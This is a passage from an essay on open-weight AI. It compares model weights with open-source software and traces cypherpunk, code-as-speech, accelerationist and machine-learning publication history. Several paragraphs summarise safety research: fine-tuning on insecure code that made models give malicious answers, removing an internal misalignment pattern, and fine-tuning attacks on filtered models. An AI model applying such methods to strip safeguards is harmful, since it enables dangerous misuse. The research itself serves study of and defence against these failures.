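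Model weights are harder to inspect than source code, which weakens the analogy with open source software. Josh Batson, who studies the internal workings of models at Anthropic, told Lawfare that an engineer can step through an ordinary program and see which line did what, but that a trained model is more like a trained horse. Anyone can look at a file of weights, as they could at the test files in xz, but they will learn very little from it. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) compares open-weight models with proprietary desktop software, and reserves the comparison with open source software for models released with their data and code. People who run open models at home disagree about whether the open source label fits. *Open AI in the Wild* (2026), a study of the Reddit forum r/LocalLLaMA, found purists who demanded the training data and code, and pragmatists who cared more about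 what they could do with whatever was released.

Repairing a model is harder still. OpenSSL's developers fixed Heartbleed by adding a check that discards any request whose stated length is longer than the request itself. Kimi K3 has no equivalent line of code for Moonshot to change. A developer who learns that a model gives dangerous advice has to train it further, which changes many of its numbers at once and can alter behaviour the developer didn't mean to change. Outsiders can fine-tune their own copies, but they can't easily contribute those repairs, because Moonshot has no simple way to combine a thousand copies into its next model as Torvalds could combine a thousand patches. Raymond thought treating users as co-developers was central to the method, and open-weight AI mostly lacks this.

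The repaired version then has to reach people. Nvidia and its co-signers concede that developers can't control weights after releasing them, and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. Old copies of OpenSSL also stayed in use, but the owner of a vulnerable website wants the fix because the flaw exposes the owner's own data. Someone with an old copy of a model may prefer to keep it, especially after removing its safeguards, and other people bear the harm.

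### What outsiders have learned from weights

Weights are hard to read, but researchers have made some progress in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) sorts research by the access it requires. A closed service returns text, sometimes with probabilities, which allows limited and noisy evaluation. With the weights, researchers can also see the model's internal states, the numbers it computes on the way to an answer, which are enough for many interpretability questions. To find out how training data led to a behaviour, researchers often need the data and checkpoints too.

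Researchers can find some safety failures without open weights, but they then depend on the access a company gives them. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, a closed OpenAI model, on 6,000 examples in which an assistant supplies code with security holes and doesn't mention them. The fine-tuned model then gave malicious answers about 20% of the time to a selected set of questions that had nothing to do with code, while the original model gave none. The researchers used OpenAI's fine-tuning service, so the experiment depended on OpenAI offering that service and letting them use that data.

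Open weights let outside researchers investigate why a model misbehaves. For *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Anna Soligo, Edward Turner and colleagues fine-tuned an open-weight Qwen model until it gave harmful answers. They recorded its internal states during harmful and harmless answers, averaged each group and subtracted one average from the other to find a pattern associated with the harmful answers. Removing this pattern from other misbehaving versions, including some trained on different data, eliminated most of the harmful behaviour. An ordinary customer of a closed service can neither record nor change those states. OpenAI's own researchers reported a comparable pattern inside GPT-4o in June 2025, so a closed developer can do such work itself. But outsiders can't repeat it on GPT-4o, while anyone with suitable hardware can rerun the Qwen experiment.

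Some experiments require changing what goes into training, which neither a developer's service nor a download of finished weights allows. In *Deep ignorance*, Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues asked whether a model could be safer to release if it had never learned dangerous material. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites their work on curating training data. They trained several models of 6.9 billion weights from scratch, after filtering out text on biology that could help someone make a weapon. They then tried to undo the protection by fine-tuning the models on up to 300 million tokens of the kind of text they had removed. The filtered models resisted this fine-tuning more than ten times as long as models with earlier protections, and did no worse on unrelated tasks. They could still use dangerous information that someone put into the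 prompt. The models were small and the tests used stand-ins for truly dangerous knowledge, so the result is weaker evidence about a model the size of Kimi K3.

Open weights also let more people do this kind of work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that leading models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, an amount few universities could pay. Testers who have the weights can attack a model with the same tools a criminal would use, as *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) points out, while testers of a closed service can only probe it from outside.

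### How far the analogy holds

Torvalds thought that finding a fault in software was harder than fixing it. For AI models, fixing tends to be harder. Millions of people use closed models and come across bad answers without seeing the weights. Open weights help most with working out what caused a fault once someone has found it. This contributes to safety, but more narrowly than Raymond promised for software, and the contribution grows considerably when developers also publish the data and training code.

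Open-weight models have almost the same free-rider problem as OpenSSL, which thousands of companies used but hardly anyone paid to check. A model's download count is a poor guide to how many people have examined it. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* finds that private companies currently have little incentive to develop robust safeguards for the most capable open-weight models.

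A developer could also let chosen researchers work with a model's internal states without publishing the weights. Soligo and colleagues could have run their experiment that way without uncontrolled copies getting out. The drawback is that the developer decides who gets access. Nobody choosing auditors for xz would have picked Freund, who told the mailing list that he wasn't a security researcher and started looking because his logins were half a second slow. But Freund could trace the delay to particular files and see what they did, while someone who gets an odd answer from a downloaded copy of Kimi K3 can rarely trace it to a cause inside the model yet.

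## The claim that the state should keep out

Raymond and Stallman gave different reasons for sharing code, but neither was mainly worried about governments. Other programmers in the same years published code so that no government could take it back. They thought the state should not decide who may have a technology, which is the central claim of techno-libertarianism.

### The cypherpunks

The cypherpunks were programmers and cryptographers who began meeting near San Francisco in 1992. They wanted everyone to have strong encryption, which scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. At the founding meeting Timothy May, a former Intel physicist, read out *The Crypto Anarchist Manifesto* (May, 1992), which he had written four years earlier. He predicted that encryption would let people talk, trade and sign contracts without learning each other's names, and that governments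 would then struggle to tax people, regulate business or keep secrets.

May's manifesto is more a forecast than a moral argument. He wrote that officials would have many valid concerns about the technology, and he expected criminals to use it, even for markets in extortion and assassination. But he thought none of this would stop it.

The forecast was about half right. Silk Road, an anonymous drug market, opened in 2011, and criminals now routinely collect ransoms in cryptocurrency. But the FBI found and arrested Silk Road's operator in 2013, and governments still collect taxes.

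May says in *Cyphernomicon*, a long guide to the group's ideas, that he copied the style of the Communist Manifesto as a joke. His politics were close to Ayn Rand's. May (1996) compared the world he foresaw to Galt's Gulch, the valley where the heroes of her novel *Atlas Shrugged* hide from the state. But he told newcomers that many on the group's mailing list cared only about privacy, and that some wanted to take power away from multinational corporations.

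In *A Cypherpunk's Manifesto* (1993), Eric Hughes, a mathematician and another founder, gave more of a justification. He argued that an open society needs privacy, which he defined as the power to choose what to reveal about oneself. He reasoned that companies and governments gain by talking about people, so nobody should expect them to stop. People therefore have to protect themselves, and somebody has to write the software. Hughes used Brand's line about information wanting to be free as a warning, because information about people will also spread unless they encrypt it.

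The cypherpunks published their code for anyone in the world to use. "We don't much care if you don't approve," Hughes wrote, adding that "a widely dispersed system can't be shut down". Stallman wanted users to have the source code because it gave them control over their computers. Hughes also wanted code published because publication is irreversible, which is what people who worry about open-weight models object to.

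### Barlow's declaration

In February 1996 President Clinton signed a telecommunications law that made it a crime to send indecent material to minors online. John Perry Barlow, a former cattle rancher and Grateful Dead lyricist, had co-founded the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a group that defends civil liberties online. Barlow (1996), in *A Declaration of the Independence of Cyberspace*, told the governments of the industrial world, "You have no sovereignty where we gather."

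He argued that governments need the consent of the governed, and that people online had never given it. He also argued that cyberspace was not inside anyone's borders, and that nobody could use physical force to keep order there because nobody had a body there. He said its users already had unwritten rules and would settle their own conflicts by something like the Golden Rule.

Most of Barlow's argument is weak. Americans who went online had voted in the same elections as those who didn't. Barlow conceded that governments still ruled people's bodies, and that is usually enough to let them regulate the internet, since the people who post files and the computers that store them are all in some country. He predicted that China's "guard posts" would hold off the contagion of liberty only for a short time, but China still filters the internet thirty years later.

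The American state also did more for Barlow's cause than he expected. In 1997 the Supreme Court struck down the indecency rules. Section 230 of the same law protects websites from most lawsuits over what their users post, and it gave internet companies much of the freedom they later enjoyed.

Barlow later put more weight on the effort that independence would take. Wired's *It's Been 20 Years Since This Man Declared Cyberspace Independence* quotes him as saying that independence "wasn't a slam dunk", and that he wouldn't have started EFF if it had been. His best example was copyright. The music industry sued the file-sharing service Napster out of business, but BitTorrent, which has no central company to sue, survived.

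### Bernstein and the export rules

While Barlow was writing, the US government treated strong encryption as a weapon. Exporting it required a licence, and putting a program on the internet counted as exporting it. Officials feared losing intelligence if terrorists, drug smugglers and foreign armies could hide their messages. Prosecutors investigated Phil Zimmermann, who had released his encryption program PGP for free in 1991, but dropped the case in 1996.

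Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, asked the State Department whether he could publish Snuffle, an encryption program he had written. Officials told him that he needed a licence for the source code, the plain-English instructions and the academic paper, though they dropped the demand about the paper after he sued in 1995. With EFF's support, Bernstein argued that source code is speech, so requiring official permission to publish it is a prior restraint, a form of advance censorship that American courts almost never allow.

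In *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999), the Ninth Circuit accepted by two votes to one that source code is speech. The majority reasoned that programmers write source code for other people to read as well as for computers, and that cryptographers use it to explain ideas much as mathematicians use equations. The government replied that code is different because it can control a machine. The judges answered that a little functionality does not remove free speech protection, since computers would soon obey spoken commands too. Their prediction was a good one, as people now operate language models by typing ordinary English, which is still considered speech.

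But the export rules also had unusually bad procedures. Officials could refuse a licence whenever an export seemed inconsistent with national security or foreign policy. Applications referred to the President had no deadline, and applicants could not challenge a refusal in court. The rules exempted printed books but covered the same code on a floppy disk. They also restricted encryption programs but not hash functions (programs that turn any input into a short, fixed-length output). Bernstein wrote Snuffle partly as a joke about this, building an encryption program from a hash function.

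The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* records that the Ninth Circuit withdrew the ruling in September 1999 so that a larger panel could rehear the case. The government then loosened the rules on open source encryption, and in April 2000 the court sent the case back to the lower court without deciding it. Bernstein said the new rules were still too strict, but in 2003 a judge held that he no longer had standing to sue. The case set no binding precedent, though the cypherpunks got most of the policy they wanted.

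In 2000, in a similar case about encryption, the Sixth Circuit held that source code is protected speech, but left a lower court to decide whether the export rules were still justified. In 2001 the Second Circuit agreed that a program for unlocking copy-protected DVDs could count as speech, but upheld the ban on distributing it because the ban was aimed at what the program did.

### Whether the argument covers weights

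Defense Distributed publishes files for making guns on 3D printers, and New Jersey made it a crime to send such files to residents who don't have a gun maker's licence. The company argued that all computer code is speech. In *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey* (2026), three Third Circuit judges unanimously disagreed, holding that the First Amendment can cover code, but not purely functional code with no expressive purpose or use.

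The judges borrowed an argument from the legal scholar Orin Kerr. The Sixth Circuit had protected source code because it is a good way to convey ideas about programming. Kerr argued that the same standard would protect bank robbery, because robbing a bank is an excellent way to teach someone how to do it.

*Is Code Protected Speech?* (2026) identifies five factors in the court's new test. The judges weren't considering AI, but one can easily compare a file of model weights with Bernstein's program and apply the same factors to both.

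| What the court asks | Bernstein's Snuffle | A published file of weights |
|---|---|---|
| What kind of code is it? | Source code, under four printed pages | Billions of numbers or more, which nobody can read directly |
| How do people use it? | Cryptographers read and test it | Mostly by running it, though some researchers study or alter it |
| Who is communicating with whom? | One cryptographer with others | Mostly a person with a machine, sometimes one researcher with another |
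| What is it for? | To demonstrate a method and mock the export rules | To produce the model's outputs |
| What does it communicate? | An algorithm | Little, until someone runs or analyses it |

The argument that the First Amendment protects publishing software is weak for model weights. In *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, Rozenshtein (2024) compares weights to object code, the form of a program that a computer runs. The Ninth Circuit had declined to give an opinion on whether object code is protected speech. In *Securing the Weights*, Trevino and Nikolich (2026) also treat publishing weights as conduct, not speech.

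Some advocates of openness have invoked the First Amendment. The Abundance Institute's *Public Interest Comment* (2024) told the US government that the amendment limits the government's power over the publication of open models. The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT, 2024) argued more cautiously that officials might have to tailor their rules to satisfy it.

The Ninth Circuit's reasoning gives them some support. The court valued source code partly because other cryptographers could compile it and test the author's claims. Machine-learning researchers also publish weights so that others can test their claims. When Ai2 releases Olmo 3's checkpoints with a paper explaining them, the release looks much like scientific communication. Kerr's objection still applies, because a lock is also the best evidence of how it works. I expect a court to protect some releases by researchers without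 recognising a general right to publish any model.

Rozenshtein allows for other exceptions. A ban on weights might violate the rights of people who want to use a model, although he notes that most of them use hosted models. The First Amendment would apply if someone published weights as a protest against regulation, but the government could still win if it had an important reason unrelated to suppressing the message.

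The Supreme Court may yet change the test. The docket for *Defense Distributed v. Davenport* (2026) shows that the company asked for review in August 2026 and that New Jersey filed its opposition on 25 November. The case is poorly suited to settling what code is, because the company never explained what each of its files expressed and turned down a chance to add those details.

### What the critics say

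Richard Barbrook and Andy Cameron, two lecturers in London, attacked this way of thinking before Barlow wrote his declaration. In *The Californian Ideology* (1995) they described a mixture of hippie individualism and free-market economics, united by a belief that technology would make everyone free. They said its followers had forgotten that the US military funded the early internet and that California's prosperity depended on public dams, roads and universities. They also noted that Thomas Jefferson, whom such writers admired, owned slaves, and they expected the new freedom to belong to a well-paid minority served by everyone else. Louis Rossetto, who edited *Wired*, replied that Europe had fallen behind because of state direction.

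Paulina Borsook, a journalist who knew the culture from writing for *Wired*, made a similar complaint in *Cyberselfish* (2000). She asked why people who had gained so much from public education, defence contracts and enforceable patents talked about government as if it had only got in their way.

Public funding is a fair answer to people who claim they developed the technology alone. It is a weaker objection to the claim that the state should not control who has a technology, because paying for research doesn't normally give a government the right to decide who may read it. People often cite public funding as a reason to publish research.

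Langdon Winner, a political theorist, raised a more serious objection in *Cyberlibertarian Myths and the Prospects for Community* (1997). He argued that cyberlibertarians defend the freedom of individuals and then quietly extend it to enormous companies. His main example was a 1994 manifesto that talked about personal liberty while asking the government to let cable and telephone companies work together. The same mistake is easy to make with AI. Bernstein was a student with four pages of code, and the case for leaving him alone doesn't automatically cover a company that has spent hundreds of millions of dollars on a model. A defender can correctly answer that students also get the weights when a company publishes them, but this is an argument about consequences and needs evidence.

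Fred Turner, a historian of media, traced the ideas back through Stewart Brand in *From Counterculture to Cyberculture* (2006). Brand's *Whole Earth Catalog* sold tools and books to people who had moved to communes in the late 1960s. They had given up on politics and hoped that better tools and a changed consciousness would replace it. Turner observes that in communes without formal rules, women did much of the housework and charismatic men usually held power, which was harder to see and challenge because it was informal.

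Open source projects have some of this trouble. The xz project had no rule about who had to approve a new maintainer, which made it easier for the attackers to take over. But unhappy users of an open program can copy the code and start a rival version, which people in a commune can't do with the land.

### Golumbia's charge against open source

David Golumbia, who taught English at Virginia Commonwealth University, went further than any of them. In his posthumous book *Cyberlibertarianism* (2024), he argues that cyberlibertarianism is a right-wing politics that spreads even among people who think they are on the left, because it borrows the language of rebellion. Its effect, he says, is to stop democratic governments from choosing which technologies their societies should have. He counts open source as part of this politics, along with open access publishing, encryption and net neutrality,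 and he thinks words such as "open" and "decentralised" hide more than they explain.

The claim that the state should keep out doesn't describe what free software advocates believe. Stallman proposed a tax to pay for programmers, and copyleft works only because courts enforce it. In the 2000s, Lula's left-wing government in Brazil promoted free software in public offices, and a Communist-led government in the Indian state of Kerala used it in schools. Golumbia has a better case against Raymond, an outspoken libertarian who helped replace the name "free software" with the less political "open source".

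*David Golumbia's Cyberlibertarianism*, a hostile review in the journal *Logos*, criticizes Golumbia for putting Stallman, EFF, Facebook and the investor Peter Thiel under one label and ignoring their quarrels. It also points out that he confuses two lawsuits about surveillance. Its most useful point is that people can join forces over one law without sharing a philosophy, whereas Golumbia is suspicious when left and right work together against the state.

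Bernstein's case, for example, drew supporters who could hardly all have held one ideology. Stallman, Zimmermann and the security expert Bruce Schneier gave declarations in support of him. The American Civil Liberties Union, Human Rights Watch, the National Association of Manufacturers and the conservative Free Congress Foundation all backed a friend-of-the-court brief.

Golumbia could reply that he cares about effects, not motives. He does say that many followers don't realise whom they are helping, and this version of the argument holds up better against the review. Once a program is everywhere, no elected government can withdraw it, whatever the politics of the person who published it. But that constrains left-wing and right-wing governments alike, so it is odd to call the effect right-wing. And if a company keeps its model closed, the company makes the decisions, and voters didn't elect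 it either.

Boucher and McAvan (2026), in *The Digital Tech Broligarchy's Interest in Left-Wing Science Fiction*, extend the idea of the Californian Ideology to the people who run AI companies and say it is pervasive in the industry. Much of their evidence is thin, since it consists of a shared fondness for Iain M. Banks's novels, in which benevolent machines look after everyone. One of the admirers they name, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, has called for AI development to slow down, which one would not expect from someone who wants the state to keep out.

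### Effective accelerationism, Andreessen and Buterin

Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, is the nearest thing to a new cypherpunk movement in AI. It began on Twitter in 2022, and its name plays on effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good it can and has put a lot of money into AI safety. Its best-known founder used the name Beff Jezos until *Forbes* identified him in late 2023 as Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who had worked at Google and then started a chip company.

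The founders' argument starts from physics:

1. Matter with a steady supply of energy tends to arrange itself in ways that capture and use up more of it.
2. Life does this well, intelligent life does it better, and markets and machines do it better still.
3. Civilisation therefore tends to grow by using more energy, and AI is the next step.
4. People should help this along, and should resist any central authority that tries to slow or steer it.

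The fourth step doesn't follow from the others. A wildfire also uses up energy efficiently, but that is no reason to help it spread. The first step is weak too, because it turns a hypothesis about certain physical systems into a rule about history. And if growth were a law of nature, it wouldn't need a movement to promote it.

Accelerationists also have an argument that doesn't depend on physics. They say nobody knows in advance which uses of AI will turn out well, so many people trying things will discover more than a few officials choosing for them. They also argue that if the government licenses AI, the big companies will get the licences, leaving a few firms and officials in control of the technology. This idea is much older and owes a lot to the economist Friedrich Hayek, and it is why many accelerationists favour open models.

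Marc Andreessen brought these ideas to a larger audience. He co-founded Netscape, whose browser code gave the open source movement its start, and now runs the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) says that technology and markets have produced nearly all human progress, and that slowing AI down will lead to deaths from disease, accidents and war that AI could have prevented. He compares this to murder. He lists "existential risk", "tech ethics" and "trust and safety" among the enemy's slogans, and names Beff Jezos and Rand's hero John Galt among his patron saints.

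Delaying AI does have victims, and they are easy to overlook. But Andreessen counts only the deaths that AI might prevent, not those it might cause, which isn't enough to judge whether a particular restriction is worth it. A few months earlier, in *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023), he wrote that governments should put no regulatory barriers in the way of open source AI. He also had a financial stake in the outcome. By the end of 2023, his firm had invested in Mistral, a French company that releases open-weight models, and in OpenAI, which keeps most of its models closed.

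Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum and knows the cypherpunk tradition well, answered Andreessen in *My techno-optimism* (2023). He agrees that technology has done enormous good and that delay is harmful. But he thinks AI is different, because it could become more capable than people and escape their control, and because attempts to make it safe could give one group too much power. His alternative is d/acc, where the d stands mainly for defence and decentralisation. He wants people to speed up technologies that protect them, such as vaccines, better indoor air, secure software, and tools that help readers spot false claims. He reasons that easily defended places, like mountainous Switzerland, have found it easier to stay free.

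Buterin keeps the cypherpunks' distrust of central power but drops May's fatalism. His proposal is harder to carry out with AI than with vaccines. A model that finds security holes can help a website's owner or someone trying to break in, so it's often unclear which projects count as defensive. In a follow-up in January 2025, he was willing, as a last resort, to let international bodies cut the world's supply of large-scale computing power by 90% or more for a year or two, which May would have opposed.

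### The fight over SB 1047

These arguments were applied to a specific bill in 2024, when the California state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047. In its final form, the bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10^26 computing operations. It would have required developers to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes, meaning mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage, and to be able to shut a model down.

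Opponents said the bill would end open releases, because nobody can shut down a model that strangers have downloaded or guarantee that none of them will fine-tune it to do serious harm. The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, whose start-up was backed by Andreessen Horowitz, wrote that the shutdown rule would devastate the open source community. Meta and Andreessen Horowitz also opposed the bill. Elon Musk, who often criticizes regulators, supported it.

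Wiener and the bill's sponsors, which included the Center for AI Safety's political arm, responded by amending the bill and defending it. The shutdown duty would apply only to copies that the developer still controlled. Someone who spent more than $10 million fine-tuning a model would become responsible for the new version. Start-ups and academics would be exempt because they don't spend $100 million on training. Wiener also denied that developers would go to prison for failing to foresee a disaster. Earlier drafts threatened perjury charges only for lying to the state, and he later removed them.

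The amendments dealt with the shutdown problem but not with every other objection. An exempt start-up may still depend on weights from a company that isn't exempt, so a rule that discouraged Meta from releasing its models could hurt people the bill didn't cover. But the duty of care covered only catastrophes, and a company with good evidence that its model couldn't help cause one could still release it.

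Critics used the free-speech argument as well. Salib, Bloomfield and Rozenshtein (2024), in *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem*, disagreed about whether the bill was wise but agreed that it was constitutional. An earlier version required developers either to certify that a model lacked extremely hazardous abilities or to take precautions against their use. The three acknowledged that a developer probably couldn't take such precautions after publishing the weights, so the bill would block some open releases. But it would do so because of what the models could do, just as a ban on outdoor fires in a dry summer stops protesters from burning effigies without censoring anyone. They said the law would become vulnerable if officials rejected certificates without reading them or deliberately set a standard that nobody could meet. The export rules in Bernstein's case were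 struck down for similar faults.

The legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. He objected that it singled out the most expensive models, when smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and that it ignored whether a model was used in a risky setting. He didn't rely on free speech or open source. Advocates of openness got the result they wanted, but the governor's reasons would support a broader law as easily as no law.

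### The free-speech argument in 2026

In the 1990s the argument protected people who wanted to publish code, and in 2026 some of its main defenders are using it to protect what a model writes. *Why the First Amendment Protects AI* (2026), from the libertarian-leaning think tank TechFreedom, begins with a judge who could not see why "words strung together by an LLM are speech", and says she went against both law and logic.

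Salib and colleagues had already taken the opposing view. They argued that a chatbot can describe the mating habits of a beetle nobody at its developer has heard of, so its answers aren't a message from the developer to anyone. They still think courts should strike down a law forbidding AI systems to criticise the government, so they disagree with TechFreedom mainly over safety rules, such as a ban on releasing a model that will explain how to make a bioweapon.

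Protecting outputs doesn't specifically favor openness, because a company can claim the protection for a model whose weights it never intends to publish. In June 2026 EFF used "code is speech" to defend such a company, Anthropic, after the US government banned foreign nationals from using its newest models and Anthropic shut them down altogether to comply. EFF thought the order was arbitrary and possibly a punishment, since Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance. It accepted that serious cybersecurity risks might justify limited rules if the government applied them evenly. Its claim that code is "still speech" was stronger than the law supports, because the Third Circuit had rejected the blanket version of that claim four months earlier.

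The order could take the models away from everyone because Anthropic controlled access to them. It couldn't have done the same to Kimi K3, because people had copied its weights onto their own machines. For a techno-libertarian, that is a better reason to want weights published than anything in the free-speech cases.

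## How open publication became normal in machine learning

Like the cypherpunks, researchers in machine learning, the branch of AI whose programs learn from data, made a habit of giving their work away. But they first united against a publisher rather than a government.

### The editors' revolt of 2001

In 2001 the leading journal in the field was *Machine Learning*, owned by the Dutch company Kluwer. Kluwer charged institutions $1,050 a year and individuals $120. It also kept the copyright and didn't let authors put their articles on their personal web pages. In 2000 Leslie Kaelbling of MIT had started a free online rival, the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* (JMLR). In October 2001 forty members of *Machine Learning*'s editorial board, about two-thirds of it, announced that they had resigned in favour of JMLR. They included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell.

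Jordan (2001) circulated the editors' reasons in *Leading ML researchers issue statement of support for JMLR*. Fifteen years earlier, researchers had needed a commercial publisher to get their papers to readers, but now the internet could do that. Authors received none of the subscription money, and the fees kept out readers who couldn't pay. The editors wanted journals to provide access "at a cost that excludes no one".

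Kluwer (2001) answered that it provided copyediting and promotion, and that money from established journals let it start new ones. It also said that it posted accepted articles free on the journal's site and encouraged authors to post their own. According to a *Boston Globe* article that JMLR reprints in its history, Kluwer had given up its ban on personal copies only after the editors resigned.

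Shai Ben-David, a board member who stayed, worried that an online journal with no page limit would always be tempted to accept weak papers. JMLR came first among 74 AI journals in the 2002 citation rankings, which suggests that it wasn't filling up with weak papers, as far as citations can measure quality. Funding the journal was harder. Kaelbling told the *Globe* that it didn't have a bank account. MIT Press printed the paper copies but stopped after 2004 because it was losing too much money. Like the MIT hackers' free software, the journal depended on people who already had an income, in this case volunteers whose universities paid their salaries.

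### Asking for the code as well

JMLR made papers free to read, but not the code behind them. Sonnenburg, Braun and colleagues (2007) complained in *The Need for Open Source Software in Machine Learning* that few researchers in their field published code, although biologists who analysed genetic data did so routinely. The paper had sixteen authors, including Yann LeCun, then at New York University. It cited an earlier survey in which about a third of JMLR's authors said the systems in their papers were unavailable.

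"The Need for Open Source Software in Machine Learning" (2007) mainly argues that other people must be able to check results. Papers often left out settings that decided whether a method worked, and in one exchange from around that time, a group that couldn't reproduce a rival's results was told that the operating system was the cause. Newcomers had to spend months rewriting methods that already existed. Advances were also hard to combine. For kernel methods, a popular family of techniques at the time, the paper lists ten known improvements and says nobody had published a test of more than three together.

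Sonnenburg and colleagues also borrow Raymond's rule that bugs are easy to fix when enough people look at the code. They concede that hard evidence on whether open software beats closed software is extremely difficult to get, and say they argue from "moral, ethical and social grounds". That description undersells their argument, since nearly all of the eleven advantages they list are practical.

Researchers kept their code private partly because universities reward citations, and software earned few. One well-known method had 766 citations, while the program that implemented it had 78. By contrast, one version of BLAST, a biology program with a published description that users could cite, had 20,540. A researcher who doesn't publish the code can also quietly adjust a new method to get it through its tests, and rivals can't use or discredit it.

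To reward researchers for publishing their software, JMLR opened a section where they could submit it for peer review, along with a short article for others to cite. Fernando Pereira, one of the reformers, argued in *Open Source ML Software Track in JMLR* (2007), a post on his blog Earning My Turns, that resources follow academic recognition, so researchers needed a way to earn it for their software.

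By 2019, sharing code was common at the top of the field. NeurIPS, a large conference, asked authors for their code that year but did not require it. Joelle Pineau and colleagues, who ran the effort, reported that almost 75% of accepted papers came with code, up from under half the year before.

### Shared data and papers without journals

Researchers adopted shared data before shared code, because two methods are hard to compare unless people test them on the same examples. A team at AT&T tracked its progress on collections of handwritten characters from the US standards agency and the postal service. In 2009 Fei-Fei Li and colleagues released ImageNet, a huge collection of labelled pictures from the web. An annual contest began using part of it in 2010. Hinton and two students, Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, won the 2012 contest by a wide margin with a neural network, the kind of system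 behind today's language models. The result was convincing partly because every team had worked on the same pictures.

Papers moved to arXiv, a free website that the physicist Paul Ginsparg had set up in 1991 for sharing work before peer review. An article in the journal *Machine Learning* had sometimes taken a year to appear in print, whereas arXiv took days. In 2013 LeCun and Bengio started a conference, ICLR, that asked authors to post their submissions on arXiv and reviewed them in public. Early posting helps readers, and it also records the date of a discovery, which matters to authors with competitors.

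O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) found no existing list of AI researchers to survey for *What are AI researchers worried about?*, so they built one from arXiv. They collected 43,325 papers by 165,226 authors, posted in four of its AI categories over about four years. White and colleagues credit this kind of sharing with part of AI's progress. The drawback is that readers have to judge the quality of unreviewed papers themselves.

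### Toolkits, and why companies gave them away

A deep learning toolkit is a code library that saves researchers from writing the hardest parts of a training program. The researcher describes a model, and the toolkit calculates how to adjust each weight and runs the arithmetic on graphics chips. Early toolkits came from research institutes. Torch appeared in Switzerland in 2002, and Theano came from Bengio's group in Montreal a few years later.

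Companies then took over toolkit development. Google released TensorFlow in November 2015, and Facebook released PyTorch, a successor to Torch, in early 2017. That September, Bengio's group announced that it would stop developing Theano because companies were now backing strong alternatives. Paris and colleagues say that toolkits like PyTorch and TensorFlow helped speed up the whole field.

When Google released TensorFlow, its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said he hoped researchers would exchange ideas through working code as well as papers. The first public version ran on only one machine, while Google's internal version could spread a job across many. Google didn't release that capability until the following spring.

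Facebook's lab had a stronger commitment to openness. LeCun, who joined in December 2013 to set it up, has recalled making it a condition that the lab publish its research and code. When the lab released a set of Torch add-ons in January 2015, it said that science moves faster when researchers share tools as well as results. Mark Zuckerberg gave investors a more commercial reason in April 2023, saying that PyTorch had become the industry standard, which made it easier to fit outside developers' work into the company's own products.

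Google and Facebook released TensorFlow and PyTorch under permissive licences rather than copyleft ones, so anyone can build a closed product on top of them. Stallman would have called that a missed chance to protect users, but it suited companies that wanted as many people as possible to adopt their tools.

### The boycott of 2018

In April 2018 Thomas Dietterich, one of the editors who had resigned in 2001, organised a petition against *Nature Machine Intelligence*, a subscription journal that Springer Nature planned to launch. Signatories promised not to write, review or edit for it. Retraction Watch's *Thousands boycott new Nature journal about machine learning* (2018) reported 2,160 signatures within three days, and Price's *Why are AI Researchers Boycotting a New Nature Journal* (2018) cites a figure of about 3,000 by mid-May. Hinton, Bengio and LeCun signed. Motherboard's *AI Researchers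 Are Boycotting Nature's New Machine Intelligence Journal* reported that employees of Google, Facebook and IBM did too.

Dietterich argued that subscriptions shut out students and staff at poorer universities, and that open access lets anyone contribute. The petition rejected author fees too, for much the same reason. Springer Nature replied that careful editing costs money, and that spreading the cost among many readers is fairer than charging a few authors. It had a point, because publishing without charging either group works only if someone else covers the costs. In machine learning, volunteers, universities, and conferences funded by registration fees and company sponsors did so.

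The journal launched in January 2019 anyway and is still publishing. But the main conferences and JMLR stayed free, and the petition showed how quickly researchers would organise over access to papers.

One reader commented on Retraction Watch that some of the same scientists had left universities for companies that owned their work, and that nobody seemed to mind. The comment is unfair to LeCun, whose lab published a great deal, but there was a gap between what the petition defended and what companies kept.

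### Science, hackers and self-interest

There are three plausible explanations for these habits, and each predicts something slightly different.

The oldest source of open publication in machine learning is a norm of science in general. In 1942 the American sociologist Robert Merton described four norms that scientists feel bound by. He called one of them "communism", meaning that findings belong to everyone. He argued that each discovery builds on earlier ones and is therefore a product of the whole community. Discoverers can claim only recognition, and keeping findings secret breaks the norm. Merton saw that this conflicts with treating technology as private property, as companies normally do.

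The editors' 2001 letter fits Merton's norm well. They wrote about authors, readers and an intellectual community, and hardly mentioned rights to software. But scientists don't always follow the norm. In research published in 1974, Ian Mitroff interviewed scientists who studied the Apollo moon rocks, and many defended some secrecy as a way to protect their claims and avoid quarrels.

Merton's norm of sharing findings applies to every science, but most sciences don't share code the way machine learning does. Medical researchers often use the same statistical and machine learning methods to predict, for example, who will develop a disease. *Code Sharing In Prediction Model Research* (2026) found that only 482 of 3,967 such papers (12.2%) shared their code, and the figure was only 15.8% in 2025. Patient privacy can explain why researchers withhold data, but it usually doesn't explain why they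 withhold code.

Hackers built much of MIT's early AI software, but their tradition is not enough to explain how openness became normal in machine learning. In 2007, two decades after Stallman's manifesto, machine learning researchers still lagged behind biologists in sharing code. They did borrow ready-made licences, Raymond's argument about bugs, and the example of Linux from the hackers and their successors. Sonnenburg and colleagues advise readers on which licence to choose if they don't want a company to close their code.

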